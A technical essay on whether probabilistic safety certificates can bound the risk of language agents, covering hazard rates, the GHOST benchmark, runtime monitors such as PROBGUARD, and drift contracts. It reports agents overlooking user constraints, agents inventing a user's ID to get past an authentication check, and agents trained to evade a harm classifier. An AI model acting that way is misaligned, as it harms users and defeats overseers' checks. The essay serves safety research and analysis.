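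However, the walk takes about 49,800 steps on average to reach level 20. Climbing from level 0 to level 1 takes an average of 1/0.4 = 2.5 steps. From a higher level, the walk may fall before it climbs, so reaching the next level takes an average of 2.5 steps plus 1.5 times the average for the level below. The total is the sum of these averages over the twenty climbs.

*First Passage Value* (2014) calls systems like this *metastable*. Another example is a walking robot that is certain to fall eventually but walks well for long periods. The paper considers both the average time until failure and how much that time varies. The variation matters here because one run in twenty reaches level 20 within about 2,600 steps.

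The old certificate, V = 1.5^x, still works above the floor. At the floor, the expected next score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.2, so the slack is 0.2. Level 20 has a score of about 3,325, so the probability of reaching it within T steps is at most (1 + 0.2T)/3,325. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan, 2019) also gives a multiplicative form, the rule that improved the drone's bound for x² earlier. Here it guarantees that the walk stays below level 20 for T steps with probability at least (1 − 1/3,325) × (1 − 0.00006)^T.

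| Steps | Bound, additive | Bound, multiplicative | True chance of reaching level 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.0% | 5.9% | 1.9% |
| 10,000 | 60% | 45% | 18% |
| 20,000 | over 100% (vacuous) | 70% | 33% |
| 50,000 | over 100% (vacuous) | 95% | 63% |

The additive bound becomes vacuous after about 16,600 steps. The multiplicative bound stays below 100% but approaches it as the number of steps grows. Any correct bound must approach 100% when exit is certain.

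A finite-horizon bound therefore limits how long a system can run before its risk bound exceeds what the operator will accept. For the walk, the bound starts at 0.03% and rises by 0.006 percentage points with each step, so an operator who will accept a 2% risk can allow 327 steps. Getting that far without a failure does not justify more steps, because the 2% already accounted for runs without a failure.

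### What a permanent bound requires

*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) sharpens the theorem for systems with bounded disturbances, giving a condition that doesn't involve probability. The result assumes that the dynamics are continuous, the acceptable set is closed and bounded, and every disturbance in a known closed range is possible. Some state then has a positive chance of staying in the acceptable set forever only if that set contains a robustly invariant part, which no disturbance in the range can push the system out of.

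The drone's next offset is 0.8 times its current offset plus a gust. If no gust ever exceeded 19 centimetres, a drone within 95 centimetres of the centre line would always remain so, since 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.19 = 0.95. If gusts of 21 centimetres were possible in both directions, a long enough run of them would carry the drone from anywhere in the corridor to a wall, and such a run would eventually occur. The Gaussian gusts assumed earlier have no maximum, so the drone is certain to hit a wall eventually. But the chance that it does so in its first 50 million steps is at most about 10%, so it could wear out first.

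Wu and colleagues build their infinite-horizon guarantee in two stages. They first find the permanently safe part from the dynamics and the range of disturbances, without knowing how likely each disturbance is. They then use samples to show that the system reaches that part within K steps, without leaving the acceptable set, with probability at least (1 − ε)^K. With ε = 0.001 and K = 10, the bound is 99%, however long the system runs afterwards. Like the finite-time guarantees from samples, this guarantee holds only with a chosen confidence.

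Any such bound depends on some probabilities being exactly zero. Tkachev and Abate show that if every step carries an extra chance of jumping out of the acceptable set, however small, the probability of staying inside forever falls to zero from every state. Suppose a passing trolley has a one-in-a-billion chance per step of knocking the docked robot off its lane. The 2% bound for all time is then false, although over a million steps it is too low by only about 0.1 percentage points. Measurements can't rule out a chance that small. Tkachev and Abate note that a negligible change to a kernel fitted to data could make its absorbing subsets disappear. Engineers therefore need a reason beyond measurements to set a probability to zero, such as a locked door between the dock and the trolleys.

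### When small risks add up, and when they don't

Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a violation in each session, given none so far. Over 10,000 sessions, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. This holds even if the sessions aren't independent, as long as the chance in the next session is 1 in 10,000 after every violation-free history.

If the hazard changes between sessions, the chance of a clean record through session n is the product (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ), where hₖ is the hazard in session k. This product goes to zero if the hazards add up to infinity. If their sum is finite and no single hazard is 1, the product converges to a positive value and an infinite-horizon bound below 1 is possible. Hazards can shrink towards zero and still add up to infinity if they shrink too slowly.

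| Hazard in session k | Chance of a violation in 10,000 sessions | Ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 63% | 100% |
| 0.01/k | 9.3% | 100% |
| 0.01/k² | 1.6% | 1.6% |

The middle row would take about 10^30 sessions to reach 50%, so for practical purposes it differs from the last row only in what can be proved. The last row doesn't contradict the theorem about absorbing subsets, because when the hazard depends on the session number, that number has to be part of the state, and it grows without limit, like the level of the walk with no floor.

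### Do the hazards of AI agents shrink?

Most of the evidence concerns agents failing at tasks rather than violating safety rules, but the statistical question is the same. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how an agent's success rate falls as the time a human would need for the task increases. Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that a constant hazard explains this pattern. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord later concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the hazard probably falls as a task proceeds.

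The curves behind that correction have the form exp(−(t/s)^k), where t is the length of the task and s sets the scale. A value of k below 1 means a falling hazard. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that an analysis by Hamilton put k between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. With k = 0.6, an agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks succeeds at 6% of ten-hour tasks, compared with 0.1% under a constant hazard. The success rate still approaches zero as tasks get longer, so even a hazard that falls this way wouldn't support a permanent bound.

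Zhao also shows that the decline may not be happening within tasks. Suppose half of all deployments have a hazard of 1 in 100 per session and the other half 1 in 10,000. The average hazard among those still running starts at about 0.5% and drops below 0.02% after 500 sessions, even though each deployment's hazard stays the same, because nearly all the risky deployments have failed by then. Zhao proves that success curves like METR's are consistent even with a hazard that rises within each task.

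Running each task twice helps to separate these explanations. If every task has its own constant hazard and longer tasks are no harder per minute, the chance that both runs succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds at a task twice as long. Zhao describes concurrent work that used METR's repeated runs and found that hazards rise within a task. But that conclusion assumes that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. In four preregistered experiments on a synthetic task with two open models, Zhao asked for twice as many steps, and accuracy on the shared first steps fell every time. Longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the drop. A hazard measured on short tasks may therefore be too low even for the start of a long one. I wouldn't base a safety bound on either a rising or a falling hazard yet.

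### Safety constraints that an agent overlooks

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) applies the hazard calculation directly to safety. It studies tool-using agents that break a rule the user gave many turns earlier, although nobody has withdrawn the rule and nobody is attacking the agent. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete a file but back it up first, chat about other things for an hour, and then ask it to resume the job without repeating the backup condition.

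Their theorem gives a lower bound on the risk, whereas a certificate gives an upper bound. If the hazard at the k-th safety-critical opportunity is at least εₖ after every history without a violation, and the εₖ add up to infinity, the agent is certain to commit a violation eventually. If every εₖ is at least some fixed ε > 0, the chance of a violation within n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^n. Their counterexample shows that positive hazards alone don't make a violation certain. With hazards of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the agent has a 29% chance of never committing one.

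The benchmark has 103 scenarios in six areas, including email, finance and file handling. Each scenario comes with either a short history or a long one containing about 6,000 tokens of harmless conversation. The final request either repeats the constraint or leaves it in the history. With a long history, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which is no longer the company's strongest model, completed the task unsafely in 1.0% of runs when the request repeated the constraint and in 12.4% when it didn't. With a short history, the rate was 1.0% in both cases.

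Shen and colleagues count a constraint as overlooked only when the agent does the job safely with the reminder and unsafely in the matching run without it. This happened in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's matched pairs, and the rate ranged from 6.8% to 27.8% across the seven models they tested.

The experiment doesn't show that the hazard is 11.5% at every opportunity, which would make the chance of a violation within 20 opportunities 91%. Each run tests only one resumed task. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5, from 6.4% to 17.1%, is also about twice as wide as 515 independent pairs would give, which suggests that the failures cluster in particular scenarios. Violations might then be very rare for some users and constant for others, depending on which scenarios their tasks resemble. The theorem requires a lower bound on the hazard after every clean history, which a failure rate averaged over scenarios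 doesn't provide.

Shen and colleagues also built a safeguard that stores each constraint when the user states it, restores it when the task resumes, and checks proposed actions against it before they take effect. With it, GPT-5.5 had no unsafe completions in 515 runs, and its safe completion rate rose from 76.3% to 94.0%. Even if the runs were independent, zero in 515 is compatible with a hazard of about 0.6%. At that rate, the chance of a violation within 100 opportunities is 44%. The safeguard's guarantee holds only if a language model correctly recognises each constraint and later matches it to the right task.

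### Resetting, halting and renewing

Returning the system to a good state on a schedule can limit the horizon. If something moves the floored walk back to level 0 every 20 steps, the walk can reach level 20 only by rising 20 times in a row, which has a probability of about 1 in 91 million per period. The average time to reach level 20 grows from 49,800 steps to about 1.8 billion. Exit is still certain eventually, because every period has the same small risk.

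For a language agent, a reset usually means clearing its context. This removes the long history in which constraints get lost, but it also removes the constraints unless something outside the context keeps them. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) does this for a robot arm, using tools that keep the obstacle's position outside the conversation and verify the route before the arm moves. Clearing the context also doesn't restore a deleted file or recall an email. And if an agent's hazard falls as it works, resets make failure more likely. With k = 0.6, the probability that ten fresh one-hour runs in a row all succeed is 0.1%, compared with 6% for a single ten-hour run.

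Halting can make a permanent bound possible, because a stopped agent may be in an absorbing subset. An agent with a hazard of 1 in 10,000 per session that stops for good after 100 sessions has a total risk of about 1%. But the agent needs an acceptable state to stop in. An aircraft in flight doesn't have one, and an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave both copies unusable. Jobs the agent has scheduled may also keep running after it stops, and the bound covers them only if they are part of the state. An operator who replaces each retired agent still accumulates risk. A hundred agents with 100 sessions each add up to 10,000 sessions, and the chance of at least one violation is 63% again.

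The third option is to issue a new certificate when the old one expires, starting from the system's current state. If the floored walk is back at level 0 after its 327 steps, the same 2% bound holds for another 327 steps. If it is at level 10, the 2% bound holds for only 44 steps. But ten periods at 2% each allow a total risk of up to 18%, and that limit approaches 100% as renewals continue.

To keep the total risk below 2% forever, the operator could allow 1% for the first period, 0.5% for the second, 0.25% for the third and so on. For the floored walk, this schedule covers only about 295 steps in total, even if every period begins at level 0, which is fewer than the single 2% certificate covered. Such a schedule can continue indefinitely only if each period is safer than the last, either because engineers keep removing causes of failure or because the system is approaching a part of the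 acceptable set that it never leaves. It is doubtful that a language agent has such a part if its model gives every possible token a positive probability.

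## Can a language agent be described as such a system?

Searching for a certificate requires a state, a transition kernel and an acceptable set. A language model that only writes text has an exact state and kernel. A *language agent*, which is a language model that calls tools and reads the results in a loop, also depends on files, websites and people, and nobody has a kernel for those.

### A language model on its own is a Markov chain

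A language model takes a sequence of tokens as input and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A program called a decoder picks one and adds it to the end of the sequence, and the model runs again. The model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, called its *context window*, so once the window is full, each new token displaces the oldest. The probabilities for the next token depend only on the tokens in the window, so the Markov property holds if the state is the window's contents.

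*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) describes any language model with a vocabulary of T tokens and a context window of K tokens as a Markov chain whose states are all the sequences of 1 to K tokens. In the paper's toy example, the tokens are 0 and 1 and the window holds three tokens, so there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. From 01, the chain moves to 010 or 011. From 011, which fills the window, it drops the first token and moves to 110 or 111. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) describes the same construction for n-gram models, which are simpler and predict each token from the previous n − 1.

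Once the window is full, it stays full. Any full window can follow any other after exactly K steps, because K new tokens replace everything in it and each of them has a positive probability. A finite chain with this property has a unique *stationary distribution*, which gives the share of time the chain spends in each state in the long run, whatever the prompt was. Zekri and colleagues prove that after n steps, the probability of being in a given state differs from its long-run share by at most

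(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1),

where ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K steps.

Researchers trained a small network on a string of 40 binary digits and read off its transition probabilities. How fast the chain settled depended on the *temperature*, a setting that spreads probability more evenly over the tokens when high and concentrates it on the most likely ones when low. The chain took about 300 steps to settle at temperature 1 and 30 steps at temperature 2. At 0.2, it had not settled after a million steps.

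The theorem gives almost no information about how soon a real model would settle. The probabilities of all T^K full windows after K steps add up to 1, so ε can't be more than 1/T^K. For GPT-3, this limit is about 10^−9,628. When Zekri and colleagues compare their toy model with three real ones, they set ε to one in a million, which is far too high for the real models.

Still, the definitions all apply. The acceptable set could be all windows that don't contain a certain forbidden string. Each window then has an exact probability h of ever leading to that string, and h is itself a valid certificate.

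### Too many states to list

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window of 100,000 tokens has about 100,000^100,000 = 10^500,000 states, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Even GPT-3, with a much smaller window, has about 10^9,632 nonzero transition probabilities, and Zekri and colleagues note that it was trained on only 5 × 10^11 tokens.

Excluding gibberish would still leave an enormous number of states. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) argues that only a small subset of token sequences is grammatical and meaningful, and that only a few tokens can sensibly follow each one. If ten tokens could follow at each point, there would be about 10^100,000 meaningful windows, and with only two, about 10^30,000. A proof also can't exclude gibberish if an attacker can type it.

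A huge number of states doesn't rule out a proof. The ring road described earlier would have needed 10^2,000 grid cells, but because more traffic was always worse, checking a single state was enough. Nobody has found a comparable regularity in language models. Inserting the word "not" into an instruction can reverse what a model does next, so checking one window is weak evidence about similar ones. Methods that divide the state space into cells are infeasible here, since the computation they need multiplies with every added variable. Some researchers instead look for barriers in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

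So far, proofs about agents' plans have also covered only short plans. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, found that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a realistic programming task may take hundreds.

### Every string has a positive probability

A language model gives each possible next token a score z, which may be negative, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

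P(token i) = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ),

where τ is the temperature. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the example of a customer-support agent choosing between four next steps, each represented by one token. Looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking for clarification 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. At temperature 1, the probabilities are 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. An exponential is never zero, so even a token with a very low score keeps some probability.

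So the model has a positive chance of writing any given string next, whatever its current window. This means the finitely many windows without the string contain no absorbing subset. By Tkachev and Abate's theorem, a chain that runs forever is then certain to write the string eventually. The string could be a password, a command that wipes a disk, or the text of *Hamlet*. Any valid infinite-horizon bound on the chance of writing it is therefore vacuous.

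The simplest way around this conclusion relies on the fact that replies end. A model normally stops when it produces an end-of-text token, so a finished reply is an absorbing state, like the robot's dock. A bound on the chance that one reply contains the string can then be well below 100%. But an agent's loop calls the model again after every tool result, and if the loop never stops, the risk from each call adds to the total.

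Many decoders also cut unlikely tokens. *Top-k sampling* keeps the k most probable tokens and gives the others a probability of exactly zero. With k = 3, the support agent above can't deny the request. *Top-p sampling* keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Either method may make some strings impossible, so the argument above no longer applies. However, the tokens a decoder keeps depend on the window, so to prove that a string never appears, someone would have to show that the decoder cuts at least one of the string's tokens in every window where the string could otherwise be completed.

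These zeros may also change between runs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic can slightly change a model's token probabilities and may change which tokens are in the top k, so a token near the cut-off could be impossible in one run and possible in the next.

An external filter can give firmer grounds for treating the probability of breaking a rule as zero. Agent-C, a system described by Dantas and colleagues, checks tool calls against formal rules about their order while the model is still generating them. For example, a rule may require the agent to authenticate a user before reading their data. If a call would break a rule, Agent-C makes the model generate one that complies. This raised the compliance rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 83.7% to 100%, and the model also completed more of its tasks. If the filter works correctly and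 the agent can't get around it, the histories that obey the rule form an absorbing subset, and the guarantee can last forever. But the guarantee covers only the rule as written, so a filter that blocks one command for deleting a folder would not stop a short program from deleting the same folder.

The last reply is that the probabilities may be too small to matter. Suppose a forbidden command is 20 tokens long and each of its tokens always has a probability of at least one in a million. The command then has at least a 10^−120 chance of appearing in each block of 20 tokens. For a model writing a trillion tokens per second, this bound guarantees an even chance of seeing the command only after about 4 × 10^101 years.

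This is a good reason to ignore the infinite-horizon result in practice, but it doesn't show that the agent is safe. The 10^−120 figure is a lower limit, and the true chance may be far higher in some windows. For example, an agent clearing space on a full disk might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing the command that wipes the disk. A useful finite-horizon bound needs an upper limit on the risk after every possible history.

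If that upper limit were 10^−12 per tool call, an agent making 1,000 calls a day for ten years would have a total risk of at most about 4 in a million. For a million such agents, the bound on the chance of at least one failure would be vacuous. Establishing a limit that small by testing would take about three trillion calls without a failure.

### What the token chain leaves out

An agent's context window is only part of its state. Hydari and Iqbal describe the state as the user's goal, the conversation, the agent's memory, its available tools and its environment, which includes files, databases, web pages and other people. The agent's output becomes an action, the environment returns an observation, and both change the state before the next round. Two agents with identical context windows can therefore end up in different states, for example if one is working on a backup copy and the other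 on the only copy.

The kernel for the whole system has two factors:

P(next window, next world | window, world) = Σ over outputs of P(output | window) × P(next window, next world | output, window, world).

Anyone with the model's weights can compute the first factor for a given window and output. The result may vary slightly when a company serves the model to many users at once, because other requests in the same batch can affect the calculation, as Hydari and Iqbal note. The company may also replace the model with a new version, which changes the first factor completely.

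Nobody knows the second factor for an agent that works on the open internet. It would have to give the probability that a web page has changed since yesterday, that a colleague edits a file at the same moment as the agent, that a customer replies angrily, or that another company's agent sends a misleading message. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), an AI developer's report on its own models, treats the window's contents as the state and puts tools, sub-agents and the surrounding software into an "arbitrary" transition function. Such a function is enough for training, because a model can learn from samples of what happens, but a certificate needs an upper limit on the expected next score at every acceptable state. Samples from some states don't establish that limit for the others.

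A small calculation shows where the missing kernel matters. *SafeCommit* (2026) describes an agent that has permission to delete files in a workspace, but whose old memory points to a directory that other people have since started to share. Suppose the certificate's score is now 2. It will fall to 1 if the agent clears a private directory and rise to 100 if it clears a shared one. If the directory is shared with probability p, the expected next score is

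(1 − p) × 1 + p × 100 = 1 + 99p.

This is at most 2 only if p is at most about 1%. The value of p depends on what the agent's colleagues have been doing, so studying the model's weights will not reveal it.

If engineers treated everyone else as an opponent, the expected next score would be 100 and the check would fail. It would also fail for most useful actions on the open internet. The agent could instead look up who has access before it deletes anything, which would solve the problem in this case if nobody changes the permissions between the lookup and the deletion.

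Another option is to replace the missing kernel with a learned *world model*, which predicts what will happen after each action. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that accurate predictions do not by themselves make a system safe. Errors build up over a long sequence of predicted steps, and a planner tends to choose actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. A world model may also leave out facts that matter for safety but not for the task. For example, a model trained to predict whether a clean-up frees enough disk space need not represent who owns the files.

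An agent's memory raises a further problem because it can grow beyond any fixed window. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, notes that a deterministic model with a bounded window is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. He then connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM to an external read-write memory and showed that, without changes to the model's weights, the combination can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any algorithm. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) proves that language models can do this by adding their outputs to their input, even before any training. The whole sequence must then be able to outgrow the window, since a finite chain can't run every algorithm.

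*SoK* (2025), which examines trust and authorisation in language agents, concludes that predicting whether an agent will take a certain sensitive action is equivalent to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program eventually stops. This rules out a method that works for every agent, but a proof about one particular agent may still be possible, just as programmers can prove that many particular programs stop. Real memory is also finite, so undecidability adds little to the difficulty of analysing actual agents. The difficulty is the number of states, since a one-terabyte disk alone has about 10^2,400,000,000,000 possible contents.

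### Which states are unacceptable?

Even with a perfect kernel, the certificate needs a definite set of unacceptable states. For the drone, these are the positions at or beyond a wall. For an agent that should "do no harm", someone has to decide which states count as harmful.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) concludes that an agent's action can be judged only together with its context, including the user's request, what has happened so far, the agent's memory, the state of the environment, who has logged in and who may access what. In the paper's example, deleting the file with ID 13 may be routine cleanup if the user asked for it, or an attack if the instruction was hidden in a web page. The paper defines a secure action using functions that identify which input caused the action and what the user wanted, but it presents these functions as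 ideals that may have no perfect implementation.

Some of the necessary facts become available only later. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, imagine a care robot told to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18. The plan may be acceptable when the robot makes it but unacceptable by the time the robot reaches Room 15, because a clinical procedure has started there. They also argue that designers can't list in advance all the ways an agent can fail. Harm may also come after the agent has finished, for example when someone acts on its bad advice a month later. A certificate can cover that harm only if its state includes the person who received the advice.

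The usual substitute is a classifier. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful text by an *oracle*, which labels any piece of text as harmful or harmless. The oracle may be a list of banned words, a trained network or a human moderator. The paper requires that a harmful text remain harmful whatever follows, so producing one is as irreversible as the drone hitting a wall. People, however, may change their judgement as they read on. The opening of a reply may look like a scam email until the next paragraph explains that it is an example for a lesson on spotting scams.

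With a classifier, the definitions are exact again, but the bound covers only the chance that the classifier ever flags the agent. Suppose an agent causes harm in 2% of sessions and the classifier misses a fifth of those. If a filter stops every session that would be flagged, before it causes harm or reaches a flagged state, a certificate can prove that the chance of reaching one is zero. The agent still causes harm in 0.4% of sessions. The error may grow if developers train the agent to avoid being flagged, because the agent may learn to cause harm in ways the classifier misses.

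Written rules avoid the classifier, but someone has to translate them into formal language. In a test by Dantas and colleagues, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, translated task descriptions into a language used by planning programs. It produced valid code 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of the translations meant what the description meant. For the best model with special training, that share was 34.2%. Current models are much stronger, so these rates are probably out of date. But a valid translation can still fail to match what was meant, as in the earlier example of a Lean proof that omits one of the drone's walls.

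Precise rules can also fail to make an agent complete its tasks safely and correctly. In another study that Dantas and colleagues review, a safeguard blocked up to 94% of an agent's unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. Agents often found another unsafe route when one was blocked, for instance by inventing a user's ID to get past an authentication check.

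### What more computing could change

Exact verification of a language model's decisions is possible when the task is small enough. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, tested small open models on three simulated tasks. In one, Frozen Lake, the player must cross a slippery four-by-four grid to reach a frisbee without falling through a hole. Their program describes each reachable position to the language model, records the move it picks, and adds the positions that could result from that move. A standard tool then computes the exact probability of ever falling in. The models' seeds are fixed, so each model always makes the same move from the same position.

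Four of the five models fell into the water with a probability of 96% to 98%, compared with 18% for a conventional reinforcement-learning policy. The fifth, Mistral 7B, had a risk of exactly zero because it could reach only four positions. Those were too few to form a path to the frisbee, so it never finished the task.

The method uses one decision from the model for each reachable state and doesn't use its internals, so the number of weights doesn't matter. It works because the grid has only 17 states including the end state, the rules of movement are known, and falling into the water is a clear failure. Other tasks lack one or more of these advantages.

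| System and requirement | Number of states | Dynamics | Acceptable set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake: stay out of the water | 17 | Known | Defined |
| Language model alone: never write a given string | About 10^500,000 | Known from the weights and decoder | Defined |
| Coding agent on a sealed computer: never delete a given folder | Far more | Known in principle | Defined |
| Airline agent: follow the booking rules | Far more | Unknown, because of the customers | Defined where the rules are precise |
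| Assistant with email and web access: do no harm | Far more | Unknown | Undefined |

More computing could help with the second and third rows. Listing 10^500,000 states will never be possible, and even in the small tests by Gross and colleagues, one model took more than four hours on Frozen Lake's 17 states and ran out of time on a simulated stock market, where another model reached 691 states. But the weights and the computer's software contain all the information needed for a proof. A better search might find a regularity that makes a short proof possible, as it was for the ring road.

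The airline can't work out from the agent's weights how often customers will give false booking numbers, even with a faster computer. It has to measure the rate, which may change. It can also redesign the system so that the rate matters less. For example, if the booking software refuses every change without a verified login, a false booking number has no effect, and the proof no longer depends on the rate.

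Someone has to decide what the assistant in the last row may do. Suppose a user asks it to chase an unpaid debt, and it considers emailing the debtor's employer. If the people responsible for the assistant disagree about whether that email is acceptable, there is no definite acceptable set for a certificate to protect until they settle the question. Computation can help find such cases in advance and show where the written rules conflict.

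## What do guarantees built on a simplified model of the agent cover?

No one can fully specify how the open internet will respond to an agent, but researchers can record what the agent does there. Several research groups have therefore replaced the agent with an abstraction, a small model in which each state stands for many real ones, and proved theorems about that model. A correct theorem about the model can still give the wrong risk for the agent if the model doesn't match the agent closely enough.

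### A Markov chain learned from recorded runs

*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor, first called Pro2Guard, that predicts rule violations. In the running example, a household robot may be out of the kitchen for at most 10 minutes at a time while the stove is on. An expert chooses three yes-or-no questions relevant to this rule: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for 10 minutes. The answers form the abstract state, so there are at most eight abstract states, whatever else is happening in the house.

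The program then records runs of the agent and counts the transitions between each pair of abstract states. It adds 1 to the count of every transition that the expert considers possible, so a possible transition that never occurred in the runs still gets a small probability. The result is a Markov chain small enough for a standard tool to compute the probability that the agent stays safe when starting from each state. While the agent works, the monitor looks up this probability for the current state and intervenes if it is below a threshold. The monitor can stop the agent, or add a warning to the agent's prompt and let it reconsider.

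Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stops the agent below 50% predicted safety | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stops the agent below 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stops the agent below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warns the agent below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

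The strictest monitor prevents most violations but also stops the agent from completing most of its tasks. There were 68 unsafe runs per 100 completed tasks without a monitor, 25 with the strictest monitor and 29 with warnings. Warnings therefore achieved almost the same ratio as the strictest monitor while letting the agent complete far more tasks.

A second test used a driving simulator whose software contains no language model. At a threshold of 30%, the monitor raised no false alarms, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation. The shortest warning time is less than the tenth of a second the monitor takes to calculate. The longest in the test, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold of 70%, but at that threshold the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

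The accompanying theorem guarantees that, with enough recorded runs, the safety probability computed from the learned chain has at least a 1 − δ probability of being within ε of the one computed from the true chain. The true chain has the same abstract states as the learned one, and the theorem assumes that some such chain describes the agent. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers estimation errors but not errors from a poor choice of abstract states.

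The stove example shows how large the second kind of error can be. Suppose 95 of every 100 absences are 2-minute errands and the other five break the 10-minute rule. The robot then spends 95 × 2 + 5 × 10 = 240 minutes in the abstract state "stove on, out of the kitchen, away for less than 10 minutes". It leaves that state 95 times by returning and five times by breaking the rule, so the learned chain gives a 5% chance from this state that the current absence will end in a violation.

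That figure is right when the robot walks out of the door. But a robot that is still away after 9 minutes must be on a long errand, and it will break the rule unless someone intervenes. The monitor still shows 5%, because the abstract state hasn't changed. Even with a 90% threshold, it never intervenes during the absence. Recording a million more runs would only make the 5% estimate more precise. The random walk whose moves came in streaks had the same problem, because its state left out the direction of the last move.

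An expert could fix this example by adding a question about whether the robot has been away for more than 2 minutes. But in a real household, the risk may also depend on which errand the robot is running, who has phoned, and what the language model wrote in its plan 20 steps ago.

Adding 1 to the counts helps with missing transitions between recorded states, but not with missing states, because the learned chain contains only states that appear in the recordings. If no recorded run broke the 10-minute rule, the chain has no unsafe state, so the predicted probability of staying safe is 100% from every state. With the 30 runs per task that the researchers used, an accident that happens in 5% of runs has a 21% chance of never being recorded, and one that happens in 2% of runs has a 55% chance. If the agent later enters a state that isn't in the recordings, the chain gives no prediction, and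 the published procedure has no rule for what to do.

Thirty runs are also too few for the theorem to apply. With ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the household tasks need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. For driving, the same version of the theorem is impractical, because the car stays in one abstract state for more than 99.9% of steps and tiny errors in the remaining probabilities greatly affect the answer. A weaker version needs 185 to 1,016 runs, but treats every transition that never occurred as impossible. The researchers chose thirty runs to see whether the monitor would be useful with realistic amounts of data. Even with a fully certified chain, the predicted risk could be off by up to ten percentage points, so a prediction of 2% could mean a true risk of 12%.

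The warnings also change how the agent behaves, but the chain describes the agent without them. The theorem therefore doesn't extend the 14.1% rate of unsafe runs measured on these test tasks to other tasks.

### Drift as a process that returns to its average

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reduces the agent to a single number. It starts from a contract, a machine-readable list of what must be true before the agent starts, what must stay true while it works, which tools it may use, what it may spend, and how it should recover from mistakes. Breaking a "hard" rule breaches the contract at once, but breaking a "soft" one is tolerable if the agent recovers within a set number of steps.

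The number is a *drift score* between 0 and 1. The first paper omits several formulas because of a patent claim, but *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives them in full. By default, 60% of the score comes from the weighted share of rules the agent is breaking, and 40% from how much its recent mix of actions differs from that of a well-behaved reference session.

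The theory assumes that drift D follows an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a standard model of a quantity that noise pushes around while a steady pull brings it back to its average:

dD = (μ − λD) dt + σ dW.

Here μ is the rate at which drift builds up without correction, λ is the strength of the contract's recovery mechanism, σ is the strength of the noise and W is a Brownian motion. In the long run, D has a normal distribution with mean μ/λ and variance σ²/(2λ). The probability that D exceeds its mean by more than η at any one moment is at most exp(−λη²/σ²).

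Bhardwaj ran 1,980 sessions with seven models from six companies and reports that contracts kept the long-run average drift below 0.27. Compliance with hard rules was between 88% and 100%. The software that checks the rules added less than 10 milliseconds per action.

The theorem limits how often drift is high, but it doesn't rule out high drift. Suppose μ = 0.05 and λ = 0.2 per turn, and σ is set so that the standard deviation of drift is 0.1. The average drift is then 0.25, close to the limit Bhardwaj reports. A drift of 0.65 is four standard deviations above the average.

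| Period | Chance that drift exceeds 0.65 |
|---|---|
| At one given moment | 0.003% |
| At some time in 100 turns | About 1% |
| In 1,000 turns | About 9% |
| In 10,000 turns | About 63% |
| Ever | 100% |

The last figure doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. The process always returns to its average, and each time it has the same positive chance of climbing to any given level before returning again. It is therefore certain to reach that level eventually, like the drone in its corridor under Gaussian gusts. A stronger recovery mechanism only makes the wait longer.

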